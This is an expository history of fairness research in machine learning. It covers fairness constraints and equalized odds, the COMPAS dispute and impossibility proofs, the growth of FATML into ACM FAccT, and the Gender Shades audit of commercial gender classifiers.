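Muhammad Bilal Zafar and three colleagues also started from the four-fifths rule, but changed the learning algorithm instead of the data. The ICML programme lists their talk at the 2015 workshop in Lille as "Fairness Constraints". Many classifiers work by drawing a boundary through the data, accepting people on one side and refusing those on the other. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Fair Classifiers*, had the program look for the most accurate boundary that satisfies

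| (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) s(xᵢ) | ≤ c

N is the number of people in the training data. For person i, zᵢ is the protected attribute, say 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and z̄ is its average. The signed distance s(xᵢ) is how far the person is from the boundary, positive on the accepting side. The sum is the covariance between sex and distance, and c is the largest value allowed. If c is zero, men and women must have the same average signed distance.

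Zafar and colleagues used covariance because the ratio in the four-fifths rule is hard to optimise. The ratio changes only when moving the decision boundary puts somebody on the other side of it, so a small move often doesn't show which direction is right, whereas covariance changes smoothly. Their classifier also needs the protected attribute only during training, so it applies the same boundary to men and women.

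Covariance is only a stand-in for the ratio, however. Suppose two men are each at +1 and two women are at +3 and −1. Both sexes average +1 and the covariance is zero, but the classifier accepts both men and only one of the women. Zafar and colleagues found, though, that smaller covariance went with more equal acceptance rates in their data.

They described the loss of accuracy as often minimal, though it grew when the protected attribute was more closely related to the outcome. Their results were better than those of Kamishima's penalty on US census data and about the same on the German credit data. They also tried a version that could not reject any man whom an ordinary classifier would have accepted. It narrowed the gap between men and women mainly by accepting more people of both sexes.

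The method treats the labels in the training data as true, which Zafar and colleagues listed as a problem for future work. The objections to parity also apply to it, because it still aims for equal acceptance rates.

### Equal error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, moved the comparison from everyone who applies to people with the same outcome. Their paper appeared at the main NIPS conference and influenced FATML from outside. They pointed out that if two groups repay loans at different rates, parity forbids even a classifier that predicts every repayment correctly. Their own requirement, equalized odds, allows it:

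Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

In lending, equalized odds requires a bank to approve the same share of each group's applicants among those who would repay, and the same share among those who would default. Suppose that 80 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 black applicants would repay. If the bank lends to 60 of the 80 white applicants who would repay, it must lend to 30 of the 40 black ones. If it lends to 5 of the 20 white applicants who would default, it must lend to 15 of the 60 black ones. It then accepts 65 white and 45 black applicants, so acceptance rates still differ. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people who would repay. Cole proposed the same condition for entrance tests in 1973.

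A bank can meet either requirement without retraining its classifier. For equal opportunity, it sets a different cut-off score for each group. For equalized odds, it usually also has to decide at random on applicants whose scores fall between two cut-offs.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, divided into Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They counted a borrower as defaulting if he or she fell at least 90 days behind on any account within about two years. They imagined a lender for whom a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good customer, and calculated its profit under different rules:

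| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one cut-off score for everyone, black borrowers were much less likely than white borrowers to get a loan, even among those who would have repaid. The scores also predicted default less accurately for minorities. Equalized odds reduces the lender's profit so much because the lender must classify everyone as poorly as the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the lender loses money from its own bad predictions and so has a reason to improve them.

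The lender does need to know each applicant's race, a requirement Kamiran and Calders had avoided for legal reasons. Hardt and colleagues also proved that their own test has a limit. They described two hypothetical lenders, one whose score includes race directly and one whose score uses only income, which in this example fully determines the chance of repayment. The first looks like racial profiling and the second does not, but the statistics on race, score and repayment are identical. Any test that uses only those statistics must produce the same result for both lenders. They therefore recommended their test for finding possible unfairness, not for proving that a system is fair.

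### The COMPAS dispute

By then a news story had made error rates a public issue. COMPAS is a commercial score, sold at the time by Northpointe, that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk (the false positive rates). Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk (the false negative rates). ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

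Northpointe replied that a rating meant much the same for both groups. The positive predictive value, which is the share of defendants rated medium or high risk who were arrested again, was about 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. Both sides' figures were correct.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented an explanation at the FATML workshop that year. The longer version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), proves that the criteria cannot all hold when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The program correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the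 whole group that the program flags wrongly. Dividing by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
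| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In Broward County the base rates were about 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With these and ProPublica's other figures, the formula gives false positive rates of about 44 and 23 per cent, which match the published ones apart from rounding. If COMPAS had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for black ones, the white false positive rate would still have been only 27 per cent, so most of the gap follows from the base rates. But the base rates count arrests, not crimes, and if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the figures on both sides of the dispute are biased too.

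Chouldechova also showed that if courts punish defendants rated high-risk more severely, people who would not have reoffended get harsher sentences on average in the group with the higher false positive rate than those in the other group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Their paper came out that September and reached a theoretical computer science conference rather than FATML. They required a score to be calibrated, meaning that of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend. They also required that people who reoffend have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend have the same average score, x. Calibration means that all the scores in a group add up to the number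 of people who reoffend. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this for both only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the score must predict everyone's outcome perfectly.

### Living with the result

Both proofs are arithmetic, so a better algorithm cannot get around them. When groups have different base rates, a program that makes yes-or-no predictions can have all three measures equal across groups only if it never flags anyone wrongly. In 1971, Darlington had found a similar conflict between definitions of test fairness.

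A designer can still choose which measure to give up. If both groups in the example must have false positive and false negative rates of 40 per cent, then 60 per cent of the people flagged in one group will reoffend but only 39 per cent in the other, and a judge who reads the same warning in both cases will be misled. If instead the predictive value stays at 60 per cent and both false positive rates must be 17 per cent, the program can catch only about 26 per cent of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. All three measures can also be nearly equal across groups when the base rates are close. With base rates of 50 and 45 per cent, letting PPV and FNR each differ by three percentage points is enough to bring the false positive rates within about one point of each other.

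*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) argues that requiring equal rates reduces public safety. Under several of the definitions, the best policy sets different risk thresholds for detaining black and white defendants, while without them it sets a single threshold for everyone. A defender of equal error rates can answer that a single threshold causes innocent members of one group to be wrongly detained more often. The formula does not settle this disagreement, which depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a crime that detention would have prevented.

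Another response is to separate the score from the decision. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) finds that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so few of their members reach the top of a list ranked by risk. It suggests giving decision makers both an estimated risk and a separate recommended ranking. It is still unclear how people would use the two together.

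The proofs also do not apply to Dwork's definition, which compares individuals rather than group rates. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) tried to make the definition usable when a program can learn the distance between two individuals for only a sample of pairs. Its guarantee is weaker because a sample cannot ensure fair treatment for every pair. The original condition is still in use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines individual fairness in almost the same way, with a constant that sets how strict it is, and also takes the measure of similarity as given.

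## From yearly workshop to separate conference

FATML was in its third year when Chouldechova presented her explanation of the COMPAS dispute there. Barocas and Hardt had organised the first workshop by themselves. Friedler, Kroll, Wallach, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian joined them for the second, according to the call for papers reprinted in a Slovenian blog post, Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* for 2016 lists the same organisers except Scheidegger.

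| Year | Date | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 December | Montreal | NIPS |
| 2015 | 11 July | Lille | ICML |
| 2016 | 18 November | New York | Data Transparency Lab conference |
| 2017 | August | Halifax | KDD (probable) |
| 2018 | 14–15 July | Stockholm | ICML |

Only three of the five workshops took place alongside NIPS or ICML, and the Stockholm workshop came five months after the first FAT* conference. KDD, the probable host for 2017, is a data-mining conference. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (Skirpan and Gorelick, 2017) lists KDD's meeting in Nova Scotia as its venue. Skirpan and Gorelick wanted machine learning researchers to adopt an openly normative definition of fairness and involve more people in deciding what is fair.

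The organisers' questions changed. In 2015 they asked how to balance the need for sensitive attributes such as race against the limits on collecting them. All four contributed papers on the ICML programme that year were about fair classification. In 2016 the organisers also asked who decides what counts as fair, and whether there are dangers in "turning questions of fairness into computational problems". The 2018 FAT/ML call put special emphasis on cause and effect. A bank may find, for example, that people with landlines repay loans more often, but giving an applicant a landline will not make her repay, so a model that only predicts is a poor guide to what would help her.

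### Similar workshops and the asterisk

The asterisk in FAT*, pronounced "fat star", is a programmers' wildcard that stood for a group of workshops with similar aims. Alan Mislove co-organised one of them, the Workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT), which met at New York University the day after FATML in 2016. According to Princeton CITP's *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, FATML dealt with techniques that the makers of a system could use to improve it, while DAT dealt with the analysis of existing systems, typically from outside. Datta and colleagues' study of Google's ads was of the second kind. DAT's organisers accepted 15 papers and gave most of the time to discussion, led by people who had read the papers beforehand.

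A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency on the Web followed in Perth in April 2017. FATWEB's *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web* describes biases the organisers had noticed in search advertising, image recognition and online pricing. On 31 August Michael Ekstrand and Amit Sharma held FATREC, a workshop on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, products or news to users. FAccTRec lists Barocas and Venkatasubramanian on its programme committee. Another workshop dealt with ethics in natural language processing.

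FATML papers were at most four pages long, and the workshop had no formal proceedings. In 2017 the social scientist danah boyd told a mailing list of internet researchers that a full conference was "emerging" after several years as a workshop. She pointed to its track for social science, law and policy, which she chaired with the lawyer Ryan Calo, and to the choice between archival and non-archival papers.

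That choice mattered because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, while lawyers and social scientists usually need journal articles, and a journal may refuse a paper that has already appeared in full. If authors chose the non-archival option, the proceedings would print only their abstract. In the FAT* call, the organisers promised to judge all papers by the same standard and not to tell reviewers which option the authors had picked. They asked for papers of eight to ten pages. The programme chairs would also consider the ethics of each study, including how researchers protected sensitive data and whether they had consent from people they put at risk.

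### The first FAT* conference

The conference met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. Barocas was general chair, and Friedler chaired the programme committee with Christo Wilson of Northeastern University. ACM FAccT lists Ruggieri, Hajian, Kamishima, Berendt and Zarsky among the committee members, so data-mining researchers and lawyers who had worked on discrimination before FATML helped to choose the papers. More than 450 people were expected to attend, according to the press release on the ACM FAccT website. Google, Facebook, the software firm H2O.ai, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative helped to pay for the conference.

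Both keynote speakers approached the subject from outside machine learning. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government at Harvard, argued that technology designers had become unelected policymakers. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, surveyed competing accounts of when discrimination is wrong, and then discussed them with Cynthia Dwork. The conference also offered six tutorials. In one, a public defender, a statistician and an entrepreneur taught computer scientists about pre-trial detention. In another, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton explained 21 definitions of fairness and their politics to social scientists.

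The press release announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, and the published proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), contain the same number. Two are only a page long. One is by Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles on the right to an explanation, and the other is by policy researchers on automated analysis of social media. These look like the non-archival papers. If so, few authors used that option, but those who did came from the fields it was meant for.

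The programme committee gave two prizes. Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson won the technical prize for a paper that measures how much accuracy a classifier must give up for a given amount of fairness, and provides an algorithm that achieves this trade-off. Kamiran and Calders had studied the same problem seven years earlier. The other prize, for technical work with an interdisciplinary side, went to Chouldechova and three colleagues for a case study of a program that predicts risk for a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Friedler praised the study for combining statistics with social context, the kind of work she hoped the conference would encourage.

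### Gender Shades

A third paper, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), had more visible effects on industry. It tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++). Each program classifies the face in a photograph as male or female. This task differs from face recognition, which identifies a particular person, although the same companies often sell both.

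Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two sets of photographs that researchers used to test such programs. In IJB-A, a set of photographs of 500 public figures that the US government released, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin. In Adience, a larger set, the figure was 86.2 per cent. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A and 7.4 per cent of Adience, so a program could fail on many of them and still get a high overall score.

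Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and together they cover both ends of the range of skin colour. The portraits were also public and free to use. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III lighter and IV to VI darker. The set was 21.3 per cent darker women, 25.0 per cent darker men, 23.3 per cent lighter women and 30.3 per cent lighter men.

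"Gender Shades" classified faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and people in the same category can look very different. Skin type also directly affects photographs, since default camera settings favour lighter skin. The skin-type scale is skewed towards lighter skin too, as three of its six types describe people who would be seen as white. The labels for sex were cruder still, being based on names, titles and appearance, and they had only two values because the companies' programs did.

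In May 2017, all three programs made the most errors on darker women. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for this group, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter men. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. The portraits were also easy test material, with people facing the camera in steady light. Nearly all the darker people came from African parliaments, whose photographs might have differed in quality, but the pattern was the same in the South African portraits alone, which included both skin groups.

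The researchers sent the paper to the companies on 19 December 2017, without naming any of them in the text, and so gave them time to respond before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, the day before the paper's presentation at FAT*. Microsoft and Megvii followed in June. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the gap between each program's best and worst group had narrowed:

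| Program | Overall error, May 2017 | Gap, May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap, August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

The companies had not received the photographs in the meantime, so they could not have trained their programs on them. The researchers also tested two programs that *Gender Shades* had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker women, and one from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5 per cent. This suggests that publicly naming companies pushes them to improve, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too.

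### Criticism from inside the community

According to Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, part of the audience saw the companies' improvements as a victory for fairer technology, while others found it hard to celebrate more effective surveillance. Buolamwini and Gebru's paper contains support for both views. They noted that police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, and that a confident but wrong match could lead to a false accusation. Better software would make such mistakes rarer, but it would also make people easier to track.

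Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University, had a broader complaint about what he called the "mathematization of ethics". His main example was Menon and Williamson's prize paper. He thought the proofs that definitions of fairness conflict had shown that the choice between them is political, yet many researchers were still looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems. He also noticed that few papers criticised the large technology companies directly and many looked at software used by local governments instead. This is roughly right, and the clearest exceptions were *Gender Shades* and two papers on discrimination in online advertising. But Benthall thought highly of several papers, including one by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues that questioned the assumptions behind risk scores in sentencing. He wanted the conference to add a J to its name, for justice.

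Some of the people who had built the community made a related argument at the next conference. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd, Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and the sociologist Janet Vertesi warned against analyzing a program apart from the setting in which people use it. For example, a risk score may meet a definition of fairness while judges follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others. A method that suits one setting may mislead in another, and a new tool can change how the people around it behave. The researchers also argued that mathematics cannot capture everything people mean by fairness, which may depend on procedure and be open to dispute, and that the best solution sometimes involves no technology.

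There is still a good case for abstraction. Chouldechova's formula could clear up part of the COMPAS dispute because it leaves out almost everything about courts. Selbst and his co-authors' objection applies mainly when researchers treat such a result as if it solved the problem of fairness in court.

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) checked such complaints against all 224 papers from the conferences of 2018 to 2021, including 38 that had appeared only as abstracts. Some 69 per cent of the papers dealt with fairness, 26 per cent with transparency and 26 per cent with accountability (a paper could count more than once). Most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes between groups, and few were about fair procedures. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and had little on regulation. About 61 per cent of papers came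 from science and engineering, 30 per cent from the humanities, social sciences and arts, and 10 per cent from law.

Laufer and colleagues also found that researchers often reused the same data sets. Of 75 papers that used an existing data set, 14 used the US census records on income, 13 used the COMPAS data and 8 used the German credit data. Reusing data makes methods easy to compare, but researchers learn little about how a method would work in a bank or court today, which was one of the concerns Selbst and his co-authors raised. Still, Laufer's team found more legal, social science and ethics papers each year, and a growing share on accountability.

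They also surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for the conference. Respondents gave it an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of the mix of disciplines on peer review. Some wanted separate groups of reviewers for different fields. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so these answers are only a rough guide to opinion. None of those who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian.

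Several of Laufer and colleagues' respondents worried about close ties to industry and wanted the conference to be more open about them. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, addresses these ties and draws on medicine and public health, where company funding for research on a company's own products is a familiar conflict of interest. Under the conference's sponsorship policy, sponsors pay into a general fund, cannot earmark their money and have no say in the selection of papers or the structure of the meeting. This answers part of the criticism, because companies cannot buy a place on the programme. However, the policy does not cover companies' influence through the authors they employ, and it cannot stop researchers from avoiding a topic because they hope for a grant or a job.

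### From FAT* to FAccT

The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019. It met in Atlanta that January and in Barcelona a year later. Mireille Hildebrandt, who had been the invited speaker at the 2012 discrimination and privacy workshop in Brussels, was one of the general chairs in Barcelona. ACM FAT*'s *2020 program* (2020) lists 69 papers, about four times as many as in 2018. The organisers had set up separate selection committees for computer science, law, and the social sciences and humanities, but they still described the programme as centred on computer science.

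The Barcelona meeting also included time for the critics. One session was called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy", and participants spent an hour of the closing town hall discussing trends and blind spots in their research. Immediately afterwards, the conference changed its name to ACM FAccT.

FAccT has since met in Seoul, Chicago, Rio de Janeiro and Athens. Venkatasubramanian was one of four keynote speakers at the Athens meeting, held from 23 to 26 June 2025. Alongside papers and tutorials, the programme now includes a doctoral colloquium and a separate strand of sessions called CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency). The conference's leaders have also published statements on human rights and AI warfare. In June 2026 FAccT met for four days in Montreal, the city of the first FATML workshop, with nine invited speakers.
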